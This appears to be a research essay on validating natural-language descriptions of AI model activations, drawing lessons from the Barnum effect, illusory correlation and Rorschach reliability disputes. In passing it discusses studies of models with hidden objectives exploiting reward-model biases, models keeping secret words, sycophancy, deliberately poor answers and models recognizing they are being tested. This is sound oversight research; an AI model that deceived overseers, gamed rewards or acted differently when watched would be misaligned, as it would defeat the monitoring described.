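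Before they learned this, the students rated from 0 to 5 how well the sketch revealed the basic characteristics of their personality. Sixteen gave it a 5, eighteen a 4, four a 3 and one a 2, for an average of about 4.3. They also marked each of the 13 statements true, false or uncertain, and accepted 10.2 on average. All but one accepted "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself", while only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were unrealistic.

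Most of the statements probably were true of most of the students. Forer objected that such statements don't distinguish one person from another, any more than having two eyes distinguishes one vertebrate from another. He was also troubled that the students approved of the questionnaire, which all but one rated 4 or 5. The student who accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2 still gave the questionnaire a 4. *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment*, a review of the later literature, lists a dozen studies in which people also accepted general profiles as accurate descriptions of themselves.

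In *Wanted—A Good Cookbook*, Meehl (1956) proposed the name "Barnum effect" for descriptions that fit a patient "largely or wholly by virtue of their triviality". The name came from a colleague's joke about personality descriptions in the style of the showman P. T. Barnum. One of Meehl's examples is a report that a psychiatric patient finds it hard to connect emotionally with other people. This is true of so many psychiatric patients that a psychologist who reads it learns almost nothing about this one.

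Meehl's definition also covers bolder inferences that may be wrong but go unnoticed among safe statements. If a report contains nine statements that fit every patient and one specific statement that is wrong, a reader who counts correct statements will score it at 90 per cent, even though only the specific statement could have distinguished this patient from others.

A verbalizer's description can have both faults. The target model doesn't rate the description, so the students' vanity has no equivalent here. A researcher who can see the input text usually judges whether the description fits, and she can make a different error.

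### Links that are not in the data

Chapman and Chapman's 1967 study of figure drawings found that clinicians believed in worthless signs, and its second part helps to explain why. *Illusory Correlation* (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) describes both parts. In the first, 91 per cent of the clinicians reported that unusual eyes in a drawing indicate suspiciousness, and 82 per cent that a large or emphasized head indicates intelligence. In the second, the Chapmans showed students drawings, each with two statements about the person who had supposedly made it, such as that he was suspicious of other people. They had assigned the statements at random, so the drawings contained no evidence of a link between any feature and any trait. The students reported seeing the same links as the clinicians.

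In 1969 the Chapmans got the same result with the Rorschach, using answers that clinicians took as signs of homosexuality, which psychiatry then classed as a disorder. Training may not prevent this error. When Dowling and Graham ran a similar experiment with the MMPI questionnaire, undergraduates saw non-existent links for 6 of 10 statements about behaviour, while graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire saw them for 9.

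King and Koehler (2000), in *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference*, traced the error to the meanings of words. Participants studied 40 handwriting samples that the researchers had randomly paired with invented personality profiles. Their judgements still agreed with graphologists' claims, such as the claim that large handwriting goes with egotism. "Large" and "egotism" are related in meaning, and this kind of relation accounted for the bias. The bias persisted in a second experiment, in which the researchers built in strong real correlations, some of them opposite to what graphologists claim.

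Someone who reads descriptions beside the input text is in much the same position as these participants, because she is looking for connections between two texts with overlapping vocabulary. If the description mentions uncertainty and the transcript contains the word "Wait", she will probably feel that the description fits, even if the verbalizer would have mentioned uncertainty whatever activation it was given.

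Watts and colleagues add that people mostly notice the cases in which both things occur, although all four combinations matter. In an invented example, a researcher checks 100 transcripts for concealment and counts how often the descriptions mention it:

| | Concealment in the transcript | No concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Description mentions it | 12 | 28 |
| Description doesn't mention it | 18 | 42 |

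The verbalizer mentions concealment for 12 of the 30 transcripts that contain it and for 28 of the 70 that don't. Both rates are 40 per cent, so its descriptions give no information about whether a transcript contains concealment. The 12 matches would still look persuasive if they were presented alone as examples.

### Vague answers from activation oracles

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli and colleagues measured how often an oracle gives vague answers. They questioned it at 77 points in 33 pieces of reasoning about geometry, physics, logic and similar subjects. A Claude Opus model classified 49.4 per cent of the answers as vague or generic. When asked whether the model was uncertain and about what, the oracle often answered that the model was "uncertain about its calculations", which applies to most mathematical problems.

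One of their transcripts shows how easily such an answer passes for a success. The model had finished a long sum and was about to write that it would do a quick check. The oracle's answer mentioned uncertainty about "the accuracy of its initial calculation". That description would fit nearly any model that has just finished a long sum, but with the transcript open it looks like an accurate reading of what this one was about to do.

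The oracle's specific answers were often wrong. For a problem about arranging plates in a circle, its answer was that the model was considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". For one about ice cubes in a frying pan, its answer mentioned the number of fish in a pond and the eggs laid by two hens. The plates answer is more misleading, because a hurried reader may give it credit for getting the general idea of arrangements right.

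Bauer and colleagues reduced both faults by retraining the oracle, mainly with better questions and answers. Its score for concrete, problem-specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, where 0 is the level expected by chance. At first, a judge also counted more hallucinations from the retrained oracles. Bauer and colleagues attribute this to the new training data, which taught the oracles to make more specific claims, and false claims are easier to catch when they are specific. With further changes, the score for avoiding unsupported details improved from 68.8 to 84.6 per cent.

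A low hallucination rate is hard to interpret by itself, because an oracle that answered every question with "the model is uncertain about its calculations" would have a very low one.

### Safe claims and informative claims

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gives a measure of what vague claims lack. Let μ(c) be the share of all activations for which a claim c is true. The informativeness of the claim is then

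I(c) = −log μ(c)

With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. "The model is processing text" is true of every activation, so μ is 1 and the claim carries 0 bits. A claim true of half of all activations carries 1 bit, and one true of one in a thousand carries about 10. The bits from independent claims add. A good description has to be true and carry as many bits as possible, because a verbalizer judged on truth alone could succeed by always writing "the model is processing text".

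Specific claims give more information, but they are more often false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts, then had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split its descriptions into claims and check each one against the text.

| Level of the claim | Example | Judged true |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text concerns historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty | 64% |
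| Named entity | The text mentions a historical figure called Jungjong | 28% |
| Detail | The text contains a particular quotation | 24% |

Haiku sometimes put claims in the wrong category, so the exact figures are uncertain, but occasional errors could not explain so large a drop from themes to names. Smaller autoencoders may do much worse. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which a judge found only 7.6 per cent of a standard autoencoder's claims plausible.

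Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading descriptions for their themes and not for individual claims. This is sound advice for anyone who needs a claim to be true, but it also directs readers to the claims that fit the most texts. Suppose, using invented base rates, that 40 per cent of the texts in a collection are formal historical prose and one in 10,000 mentions a certain king. If a description says "formal historical prose" and such claims are right 64 per cent of the time, the probability that the text is formal historical prose rises from 40 to 64 per cent, a factor of 1.6. If the description names the king and is right 28 per cent of the time, the probability that the text mentions him rises from 0.01 to 28 per cent, a factor of 2,800. The name is still probably wrong, so a researcher shouldn't report it as a finding, but it gives her a much better idea of what to check next.

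Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that claims were more likely to be true if they appeared in descriptions of several nearby tokens. This recurrence is mainly useful for judging specific claims, since a claim that fits any state will recur regardless of the token.

All these rates are for statements about the input text, which a judge can check. No one knows the rates for statements about what a model believes or intends. If they follow the same pattern, "the model is thinking about honesty" will be right more often than "the model has decided to hide the error from the user", but it will be less useful.

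### A blind matching test

A reader can't reliably judge how well a description distinguishes one state from another just by reading it, for the reasons the Chapmans found. A better check is to hide the right answer from her. Forer mentioned that psychologists had already tested interpretations of projective tests and handwriting with matching procedures, in which a judge has to work out which person a description belongs to. Everyone in his class would have failed such a test, because all 39 students had received the same sketch.

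For a verbalizer, the procedure is as follows:

1. The researcher collects descriptions of activations from many texts and removes any passages that the verbalizer has quoted from the input, which would let a judge match the wording.
2. For each description, she puts the text that produced the activation among several foils, which are texts that did not.
3. A judge, who may be a person or a language model, sees the description and the texts in random order and has to choose one.
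4. She repeats the test after shuffling the descriptions, so that each one comes from an unrelated text. The score on this run is the floor.
5. She repeats both runs with foils that are more and more like the right text.

The floor is necessary because the right text may stand out for reasons unrelated to the description. Jakkli and colleagues gave an oracle four possible reasons for a model's change of direction, and it chose the right one 66 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 25 per cent, but a language model that saw only the few words at that point, such as "Wait", scored 47 per cent. Much of the oracle's apparent success could therefore be achieved without the activation. There were only 15 questions, so the oracle's advantage over the language model was about three answers.

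Denamganaï expresses a score as the share of the distance between the floor F and a perfect result that the evidence closes:

gain = (score − F) / (1 − F)

Suppose a verbalizer describes activations from 100 conversations about disputes over rental contracts. A typical description reads "a tenant asks about a legal disagreement, and the model is unsure which rule applies". The judge chooses among five texts, so guessing would give 20 per cent. All the numbers are invented:

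| Foils | Score | Floor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, football reports and other unrelated texts | 88% | 20% | 85% |
| Conversations about other legal questions | 58% | 22% | 46% |
| Other disputes over rental contracts | 31% | 25% | 8% |

A judge could get the high score in the top row from the words "tenant" and "legal" alone. When every candidate is a rental dispute, those words don't help, and the score falls almost to the level of guessing. The margin of error for 31 correct answers out of 100 is about 9 percentage points, so the remaining difference may be due to chance. These descriptions identify the theme and little else, and they show no sign of distinguishing conversations in which the model was unsure from those in which it wasn't.

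To test that claim directly, the researcher would use rental disputes where she has independent reason to think the model was sure of the rule. In general, the foils should differ from the right text only in the point at issue.

Denamganaï ran a test of this kind on the openly released autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, using 96 real chatbot conversations for the first and 93 for the second. The judge chose among short accounts of a conversation rather than whole conversations. A language model wrote a true account of each conversation, then made false versions by changing one or two claims, such as "trademark" to "copyright". To make sure these versions were false, Denamganaï checked that the new words didn't appear in the conversation and that a judge given the conversation preferred the true account, regardless of which account came first.

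When the foils were accounts of other conversations, the gain for Qwen was between 58 and 74 per cent, depending on the kind of judge. Against the close rivals, a language model that read the description gained only 12 per cent for Qwen and about 25 per cent for Gemma. With a floor of 0.60, a gain of 12 per cent means that the true account outranks a false one about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for guessing without evidence. The same judge gained 92 to 100 per cent when it read the conversation, so the rivals weren't unreasonably hard to tell apart. An activation oracle's answers gave a gain of 19 per cent, little better than the descriptions.

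Denamganaï's explanation is that an autoencoder's training never requires a description to rule anything out. The training compares the reconstruction with one activation and never compares a true description with a false one. A good reconstruction score doesn't solve this problem, because the score would be just as high if the verbalizer and reconstructor shared a private code that swapped "copyright" and "trademark". But such codes don't seem to explain the poor results. For Qwen, a reconstructor from the other autoencoder, which had never trained with this verbalizer, did no worse at picking out the true description.

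Both models are far smaller than Claude Opus 4.6, and descriptions of a larger model's activations might distinguish better between states. Šekrst and Geld argue that a sentence can identify a state without explaining what the state does, so even a perfect matching score would have limited meaning. A judge can match a description to its text by the topic, the style or a name, even if none of these affects the model's answer. The test is therefore much better at exposing empty descriptions than at confirming claims about a model's reasoning.

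Denamganaï also tested whether the descriptions showed if a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which the conversation alone doesn't settle. Denamganaï determined the true answer by running the model without the hint. For both models, a linear probe could detect from the activation whether the hint had caused the answer. But the autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered little of this information once Denamganaï had removed the cases they could solve by knowing the right answer to the multiple-choice question.

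## Fix the scoring rules and measure how well judges and repeated readings agree

A false-alarm rate depends on which descriptions a grader counts as alarms, and that decision can be close. To measure whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognized tests, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a grader judge each description of its activations. The grader counted "Hausa/Yoruba MMLU-style question conventions" as recognizing a test because it names a benchmark, but not "Indian chemistry exam format", which names only a kind of exam. A different grader might have accepted both or neither, which would have changed the measured rate for the same descriptions.

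Two examiners can disagree in the same way about an answer to an inkblot. Psychologists therefore wrote down scoring rules, had several people score the same records independently, and calculated how well the scores agreed.

### Write the rule before scoring

In the audit of a model with a hidden objective, Claude Opus 4.6 graded the auditing agents' reports. Two of the researchers first graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grader's instructions until its verdicts matched theirs. They then froze the instructions and applied them to every run. Freezing the instructions stops researchers from changing them later to favour a result. However, the match on those 22 reports doesn't measure the grader's reliability, because the researchers adjusted the instructions to produce it. They would have to grade new reports to find out how often the grader agrees with them.

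A mechanical rule gives every scorer the same result, but that result can still be wrong. Li and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right word appeared anywhere in its first 20 tokens. This rule marks a wordy model wrong if it reaches the right answer a little later. In one case it also gave a verbalizer credit because the right word appeared inside a longer word.

### Agreement beyond chance

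Percentage agreement is the share of cases that two judges score alike. It is easy to understand but misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. If one judge finds deception in 5 per cent of descriptions and another never finds any, they agree 95 per cent of the time, even if the second judge did not read the descriptions.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

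κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, p_e is the agreement expected by chance, and a and b are the shares of cases that each judge marks "yes". Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the two judges above, a is 0.05 and b is 0, so p_e is 0.95. The observed agreement is also 0.95, so kappa is 0.

Kappa suits verdicts such as yes and no. For numerical scores, researchers use the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which compares differences between cases with differences between judges. For two judges, a common version is

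ICC = (B − W) / (B + W)

B is twice the variance of the cases' average scores, and W is half the squared difference between the two judges' scores for a case, averaged over all cases. In an invented example, one judge rates four descriptions for specificity as 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the other rates them 3, 5, 7 and 9. B is 13.3 and W is 0.5, so the ICC is 0.93. An ordinary correlation would be 1, because the second judge always scoring one point higher doesn't affect it.

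Now suppose the descriptions are more alike, and the judges give 5, 5, 6, 6 and 6, 6, 7, 7. They still differ by one point on every description, but the ICC falls to 0.14 because one point is large compared with the differences between these descriptions. An ICC measured on a varied collection is therefore weak evidence of how well judges can rank descriptions that resemble one another.

### The dispute over Rorschach scoring

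For many years psychologists accepted Exner's claim that agreement between scorers was 0.85 or better on every variable in his system. Wood and colleagues challenged this claim in 1996. In 2000, Acklin and colleagues had two graduate students independently score Rorschach records from a clinical sample of 20 people and a non-clinical sample of 20. Both had advanced training in Exner's system and at least three years' experience scoring with it.

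Lilienfeld and colleagues summarize the reliability of about 95 scores. The median was in the low 0.80s, but the values ranged from about 0.20 to 1.0, and about half were below 0.85. The reliability of the Schizophrenia Index was only 0.45 in one sample and 0.56 in the other. For X−%, a measure of distorted perception, it was 0.62 and 0.66. By comparison, the lowest reliability for any subtest of the Wechsler intelligence scale was 0.90.

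An ICC of 0.45 means that less than half of the variation in the scores came from differences between the people tested. Yet the Schizophrenia Index was one of the few scores in Exner's system that independent studies had supported. Both can be true because low reliability limits validity without eliminating it. In theory, a score's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of its reliability, which here is about 0.67. Comparisons between large groups can also succeed because scorers' random errors average out, which doesn't happen when assessing one patient. Lilienfeld and colleagues accept a reliability of 0.60 as a minimum for research that compares groups, but doubt that anyone should use scores with reliability below 0.80 to assess an individual. A reader who has to accept or reject one description is in the same position as a clinician assessing one patient.

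In 1997, Gregory Meyer obtained higher estimates from 16 published studies, with an average kappa of 0.86. His estimates were for groups of related scores, which he called segments, rather than for single scores. In their 2001 comment, Wood and colleagues argued that high agreement on a segment can hide poor agreement on the scores within it. Meyer's kappa for the segment covering colour, shading, movement and similar features was 0.85, but in one of Acklin's samples the kappa for the Vista response, a single score in that segment, was 0.553.

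Meyer, Hilsenroth and colleagues (2002), including Exner, replied with new data on individual scores in *An Examination of Interrater Reliability for Scoring the Rorschach Comprehensive System*. The median ICC was 0.85 when students did some of the scoring, 0.96 for experienced researchers and 0.97 for clinicians who had attended Exner's workshops. Critics had complained that nobody knew how reliably psychologists scored in everyday practice. In 69 records from one psychiatric hospital, clinicians' routine scores agreed with researchers' later scores at a median of 0.95. Meyer and colleagues also showed that samples of 20, the size Acklin used, tend to give unstable and lower estimates.

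These results are good evidence that trained people can score most of the system consistently. But they measure agreement on totals for a whole record, and disagreements about single answers can cancel out in a total. Meyer and colleagues give the example of two scorers whose totals match perfectly because each counts three responses dominated by form and three dominated by colour, even though they never agree on which responses are which.

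Another of their experiments suggests that totals can agree well even when many single responses are scored wrongly. They took 57 scored records, had a computer replace some of the responses' scores with wrong ones, and compared the new totals with the originals. The median ICC was 0.95 when the scores for 10 per cent of the responses were replaced, and still 0.82 at 30 per cent.

For a verbalizer, whether to measure agreement on totals or on single descriptions depends on the claim. Agreement on totals may be enough to support a report that descriptions mention deception more often in one group of 500 transcripts than in another. But a researcher who cites one description as evidence about one transcript needs to know how often judges agree on single descriptions.

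### Language models as judges

Verbalizers produce far more text than people can grade, so researchers usually have another language model grade it. For the measure of evaluation awareness, two authors graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the model grader on 97 per cent of them. How informative this agreement is depends on how many of the 186 were positive. The table assumes that the model grader and the authors marked the same share as positive, which means that each kind of disagreement was equally common.

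| Share marked positive | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa | Grader's positives that the authors share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.94 | 97% |
| 20% | 68% | 0.91 | 92.5% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.68 | 70% |

In the bottom row the calculation is (0.97 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.68. All three rows contain the same number of disagreements, five or six. These hardly matter when positives are common, but when only about nine descriptions are positive, the authors would reject nearly three of the grader's nine. A researcher who reports agreement should also report the number of positives and how many of them both judges accepted. Kappa becomes erratic when a category is very rare, and Meyer and colleagues treated any score that occurred in fewer than 1 in 100 responses as too unstable to interpret.

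Even a kappa of 1 doesn't show that the judges are right. Meyer and colleagues point out that a systematic error, such as misunderstanding a rule, lowers agreement only if one scorer makes it and the other doesn't. Two judges from the same family of models were trained on similar data and may well misread the same phrases. Suppose 30 of 1,000 descriptions refer to a test and another 40 only describe the format of an exam. If both judges flag only those 70, they agree perfectly, but 40 of their 70 flags, or 57 per cent, are wrong.

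The work on natural language autoencoders is exposed to this risk. The verbalizer was a Claude model first trained on summaries written by a Claude model, and another Claude model judged whether its claims were true. The hand grading is more useful than a second Claude judge would have been, because people are less likely to share a model's errors. People also make errors, such as the illusory correlations that the Chapmans found, so human graders should not see the transcript unless the scoring rule requires it.

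Bauer and colleagues had trouble with model judges even after giving the judges explicit instructions. They trained an activation oracle by rewarding it for answers that a judge approved of, and the oracle got better on some tests and worse on others. They say the main obstacle was that the judge couldn't tell good answers from bad, and they recommend reading the oracle's answers as well as scoring them.

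Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried a check that doesn't depend on a judge's reading of the activation. They deleted one claim at a time from a description and measured how much worse the reconstructor did without it. On average, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was too noisy in individual transcripts to show whether a particular claim was true.

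### More readings give more chances of a hit

People can give as many answers to the inkblots as they like. Someone who gives 28 answers has twice as many opportunities to mention something aggressive or morbid as someone who gives 14, and many scores in Exner's system are not adjusted for the number of answers. Lilienfeld and colleagues cite a study of psychiatric patients in which the number of answers correlated 0.25 with an index of suicide risk and 0.60 with an index of hypervigilance, so patients who gave more answers tended to look more disturbed. The number of answers also rises with intelligence and differs between cultural groups.

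In the 1960s, Wayne Holtzman removed the problem by developing a test with 45 blots that allowed exactly one answer to each, but clinicians largely ignored the test. Meyer later suggested asking for exactly two answers to each of Rorschach's ten blots. The editor of a leading journal objected that limiting the number of answers would require new norms and new studies of reliability and validity.

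The problem returns when a researcher takes many readings of a transcript and counts one hit as enough, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with their 50 positions per transcript. If each description has a probability q of a false hit, and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false hit in m descriptions is

1 − (1 − q)^m

| False hits per description | 10 descriptions | 50 descriptions | 500 descriptions |
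|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 99.3% |

An error rate that looks negligible for one description can thus produce false alarms in a large share of transcripts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the same number of positions from every transcript, which at least prevents long replies from looking more suspicious than short ones. Holtzman's rule of one answer per blot serves the same purpose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their rule of one hit in 50 arbitrary.

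They treat the rate in the Claude Code transcripts, 2 in 50, as an approximate noise floor. If errors were independent, this would imply a false-hit rate of only about 0.08 per cent per description. But 2 in 50 is compatible with a true rate of about 0.5 to 14 per cent per transcript, so an evaluation where 8 per cent of transcripts count as aware is not clearly above the noise floor.

If errors were independent and each description had a 1 per cent chance of a false hit, requiring three hits out of 50 instead of one would reduce the false-alarm rate from 39.5 to 1.4 per cent. But errors tend to cluster in particular transcripts. Both flagged conversations shared the topic of evaluation design, for example, and a topic like that could easily produce three mistaken hits. The researcher should therefore apply the complete rule, with all its readings, to control transcripts on similar topics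 and count how many it flags.

Testing many layers can also give the verbalizer more chances to be right. In the usual test of Patchscopes, the researcher injects one activation into each layer of the verbalizer in turn and counts the question as answered correctly if any output contains the answer. With Llama-3.1-8B, this allows 32 attempts. To check how much the extra attempts contributed, Li and colleagues trained a model on biographies of invented people, with the attributes shuffled so that a person's name gave no clue to their tastes. Patchscopes appeared to recover some of what the model had learned, scoring 0.24 for favourite sports and 0.27 for favourite board games.

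They then asked a model the same questions without activations, but with as many attempts as Patchscopes had, and it scored 0.19 on both. With a single attempt, a model without activations had scored 0.03 and 0.00. Most of the apparent success therefore came from the number of attempts, probably because there are few popular sports and board games to guess. The small remaining difference is not good evidence for Patchscopes, because the model without activations tended to give wordy answers that could run past the 20-token limit.

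On real facts, the score for naming an athlete's sport fell from 0.73 with all the verbalizer's layers to 0.16 when Li and colleagues took the activation from one layer and injected it at one layer. Some of this drop may come from a poor choice of layer rather than from fewer attempts. A verbalizer trained on the LatentQA data, which gives only one answer per source layer, scored 0.84 on average and 0.83 at that single layer. A fair comparison of the two methods would give both the same number of attempts.

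### Repeated readings of one activation

Repetition is more useful when a researcher requires the readings to agree. In consensus sampling, the verbalizer answers the same question about the same activation several times, with some randomness in its wording, and the researcher accepts an answer only if enough samples agree. Bauer and colleagues tested this on models trained to keep a secret word. When they accepted every answer, 46.6 per cent were right. When they took ten samples and required at least eight to agree, they kept an answer for only 19.4 per cent of the items, but 94.3 per cent of those answers were right.

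For 1,000 such items, accepting every answer would give about 466 right and 534 wrong. The consensus rule would give about 183 right and 11 wrong, with no answer for the other 806. The rule is good for someone who intends to act on an answer but poor for someone who needs to know whether a secret exists, since it usually gives no answer.

The 94.3 per cent figure applies only to that oracle and task. The secret is a single word, and an oracle that guesses has many wrong words to pick from, so its errors will often differ. With longer answers, someone has to judge whether two descriptions agree, and vague ones, such as remarks about uncertain calculations, agree easily. The researcher should choose the threshold using known states of the kind she wants to study, then measure its precision on new ones.

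### Neighbouring tokens

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked at the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim made at the final token appeared at the earlier ones. They found that recurring claims were more often true.

The researchers had used recurrence in a real investigation of early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka. Descriptions of its activations referred to Russian well before the reply began, even before the word "vodka". The researchers searched the descriptions from five transcripts, each with a different language, for the names of languages. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual reply and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

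This is much better evidence than a single description that mentions Russian. The search for names needed no judge, and the other languages served as a control for any general tendency of the verbalizer to mention foreign languages. The pattern also led the researchers to suspect that some training data paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language, and they later found such data.

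Recurrence across tokens is weaker evidence than the same number of independent readings, and ten recurrences in one sentence may amount to little more than one observation. Attention carries information from earlier text forward, so neighbouring activations contain much of the same information, and a phrase that causes the verbalizer to make an error at one token can cause the same error at the next.

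A researcher can also give the verbalizer activations from several positions at once. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why a model was about to reconsider its reasoning and graded the answers out of 5. The oracle averaged 1.26 when it received only the last activation and 2.10 when it received the last 50. False details also became less common as it received more activations. A poor answer from one position may therefore mean only that the information was spread over several positions.

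### Other layers, verbalizers and wordings

Disagreement between layers is harder to interpret than disagreement between samples, because the activations themselves differ. In the audit of the model with a hidden objective, descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a layer just below the model's midpoint mentioned biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers in training. Descriptions from autoencoders trained two thirds of the way up didn't mention reward models, though they often mentioned particular biases that the model had learned to exploit. Earlier work with a different method had also failed to find the general concept at later layers. Both sets of descriptions may have been accurate for their own layers, so a rule that required them to agree would have excluded the more important finding.

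The choice of layer usually has a smaller effect on average scores. On the benchmark by Bauer and colleagues, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, moving from layer 18 to layer 22 raised an oracle's score by 0.025, and using layers 21 to 25 together raised it by 0.05. A researcher should choose the layer using known cases and report the results from the other layers. If she searches every layer on the transcript she is investigating and reports the most striking description, she has given herself extra attempts at finding something striking.

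Agreement between two different verbalizers would be more convincing than agreement between samples from one, but it is currently hard to obtain. Li and colleagues trained a Ministral model to describe activations from Llama-3.1-8B. On questions about countries' currencies, it scored 0, whereas a Llama verbalizer had scored 0.79. For a text about paella and the Balearic Islands, the Llama verbalizer gave the dish's origin as the Balearic Islands, and the Ministral verbalizer gave Japan. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have trained the Ministral verbalizer adequately. Meyer and colleagues note that the weaker of two scorers largely determines how well they agree, so disagreement with a bad verbalizer doesn't discredit a good one.

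Scores also depend on how a question is worded. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalizers into oracles that answer questions, simple changes of wording moved the scores up or down by about 10 per cent. In one test, for example, the researchers could ask why a model had given a deliberately poor answer ("Why did the assistant answer with this?") or whether it had done so out of ethical concern. If one method beats another by 5 points with a single wording, the difference could disappear with another wording. A researcher who tries five wordings and keeps the best has again given herself more chances of a high score. She can avoid this by fixing several wordings in advance and reporting the result for each.

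### When accuracy and AUC disagree

Some of the sensitivity to wording comes from the threshold at which an oracle switches from "No" to "Yes". The threshold also explains how the oracle that Bauer and colleagues tested for sycophancy could have an accuracy of 0.50 and an AUC of 0.83. The oracle nearly always answered "No", and accuracy depends on those answers, while the AUC depends only on how the oracle's probabilities rank the replies.

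A small invented example has eight replies:

| Reply | Probability of "Yes" for four replies |
|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.10 |
| Not sycophantic | 0.20, 0.15, 0.08, 0.05 |

Every probability is below 0.5, so the oracle answers "No" all eight times and is right four times, an accuracy of 0.50. Pairing each sycophantic reply with each non-sycophantic one gives 16 pairs. The sycophantic reply has the higher probability in 14 of them, so the AUC is 0.875. If the threshold for "Yes" were 0.25 instead, seven of the eight answers would be right.

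Bauer and colleagues recommend the AUC for yes-or-no questions, partly because it changes less than accuracy when the wording changes. It is also better than accuracy for measuring whether the answers carry any information. But a reader with one description needs a threshold, which the AUC doesn't supply. The 0.25 threshold above was set and tested on the same eight replies. A researcher should set the threshold on one group of known cases, check it on another, and repeat the process if she changes the question or the model.

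### How a consistent answer can be consistently wrong

The oracle that always answers "No" would pass any test of consistency between samples. Its errors don't vary, so repetition can't reveal them. A simple way to see this is to treat each reading as a sum:

reading = state + shared error + random error

The average of ten readings has about a third of the random error of one reading, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of readings. Averaging does not reduce error that all the readings share.

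A consensus rule can even select for shared errors. "Apple" made up about three quarters of Qwen's wrong names for injected concepts. If a model produces "apple" in 75 per cent of its readings of some activation, a rule that requires at least eight of ten readings to agree would accept this default answer as a confident one 53 per cent of the time.

Kappa and the ICC both fall to 0 when a verbalizer gives the same answer about everything, but they don't detect an error that varies with the topic. Suppose a verbalizer reports that the model believes it is being tested whenever a conversation is about tests. Its answers will differ between transcripts and agree within each one, across samples, tokens and wordings, and a judge who makes the same mistake will confirm them. To detect this error, the researcher needs to compare conversations that share a topic but differ in what the model believes,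 as suggested for the rental disputes.

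## Compare the description with what can be said without the activation

A researcher who reads a verbalizer's description usually has the input text as well. If the text plainly describes a safety test, she learns nothing new from a description that mentions one, however accurate it is. Psychologists call what a measure adds to the information already available its incremental validity, which Sechrest discussed as a requirement in 1963. Lilienfeld and colleagues stress that because a Rorschach takes hours, a psychologist ought to learn something from it that she wouldn't learn from an interview or a questionnaire. They add that a test's incremental validity varies with what other information the psychologist has.

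### What a Rorschach added

Several studies gave psychologists information about patients in stages and measured the accuracy of their judgements at each stage. Adding a Rorschach almost never improved accuracy, whether the psychologists already had demographic facts, biographies or other test results. In some studies it reduced accuracy.

Garb and colleagues describe one of these staged studies, published by Whitehead in 1985. Psychologists and advanced graduate students had to tell groups of patients apart, such as people with back pain and people in hospital with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. They were right 76 per cent of the time with the MMPI questionnaire alone, 58 per cent with the Rorschach alone and 74 per cent with both. The two-point drop may be noise, and Garb and colleagues note that such drops were not always statistically significant. But no one could have told from the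 Rorschach's 58 per cent that it would add nothing to the questionnaire. Lilienfeld and colleagues don't treat the staged studies as definitive, because it is unclear how many used Exner's system, though Whitehead's did.

Including an invalid score in a set of tests can do harm even if the psychologist is careful. Garb and colleagues explain that when the score agrees with the interview, she becomes more confident without better reason. When it disagrees, she may give up a correct conclusion. The common advice to rely on a projective test only when other evidence supports it therefore offers little protection. It would offer even less with a verbalizer, because descriptions that merely recover the transcript will usually match what a researcher who has read it already thinks.

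The Rorschach did somewhat better when a formula combined the scores, so that nobody could give the inkblots too much weight. Lilienfeld and colleagues list these improvements:

| Rorschach score | Added to | Improved prediction of |
|---|---|---|
| Thought Disorder Index | Clinical interview | Later psychotic symptoms |
| X−% (distorted perception) | Interview rating of delusions | A laboratory measure of screening out irrelevant stimuli |
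| Number of answers, X+%, X−% and Ego Impairment Index | MMPI | Severity of illness and social competence |
| Prognostic Rating Scale | Intelligence test and one MMPI scale | Outcome of treatment |
| Schizophrenia Index | MMPI | Diagnoses of schizophrenia and psychotic conditions |
| Depression Index | MMPI | Diagnoses of depression |

Independent researchers had replicated only the result for the Prognostic Rating Scale. Adding the Depression Index raised the correlation with diagnoses only from 0.33 to 0.35, or from about 11 to 12 per cent of the variation explained. That gain was statistically significant, but another study found no significant gain. For most Rorschach scores, nobody had done a study of this kind.

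### The test for a verbalizer

With a verbalizer, the information already available is the input text. Let A(T) be a judge's accuracy in identifying some state of the target model from the text, and A(T + D) the same judge's accuracy with the description as well. The increment is

increment = A(T + D) − A(T)

This formula still credits the activation with whatever the verbalizer knows or works out for itself. A verbalizer is a language model, and a second opinion from any language model may help. To remove that contribution, the researcher can have the verbalizer write a description D₀ from the text, with no activation, and use it for comparison:

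contribution of the activation = A(T + D) − A(T + D₀)

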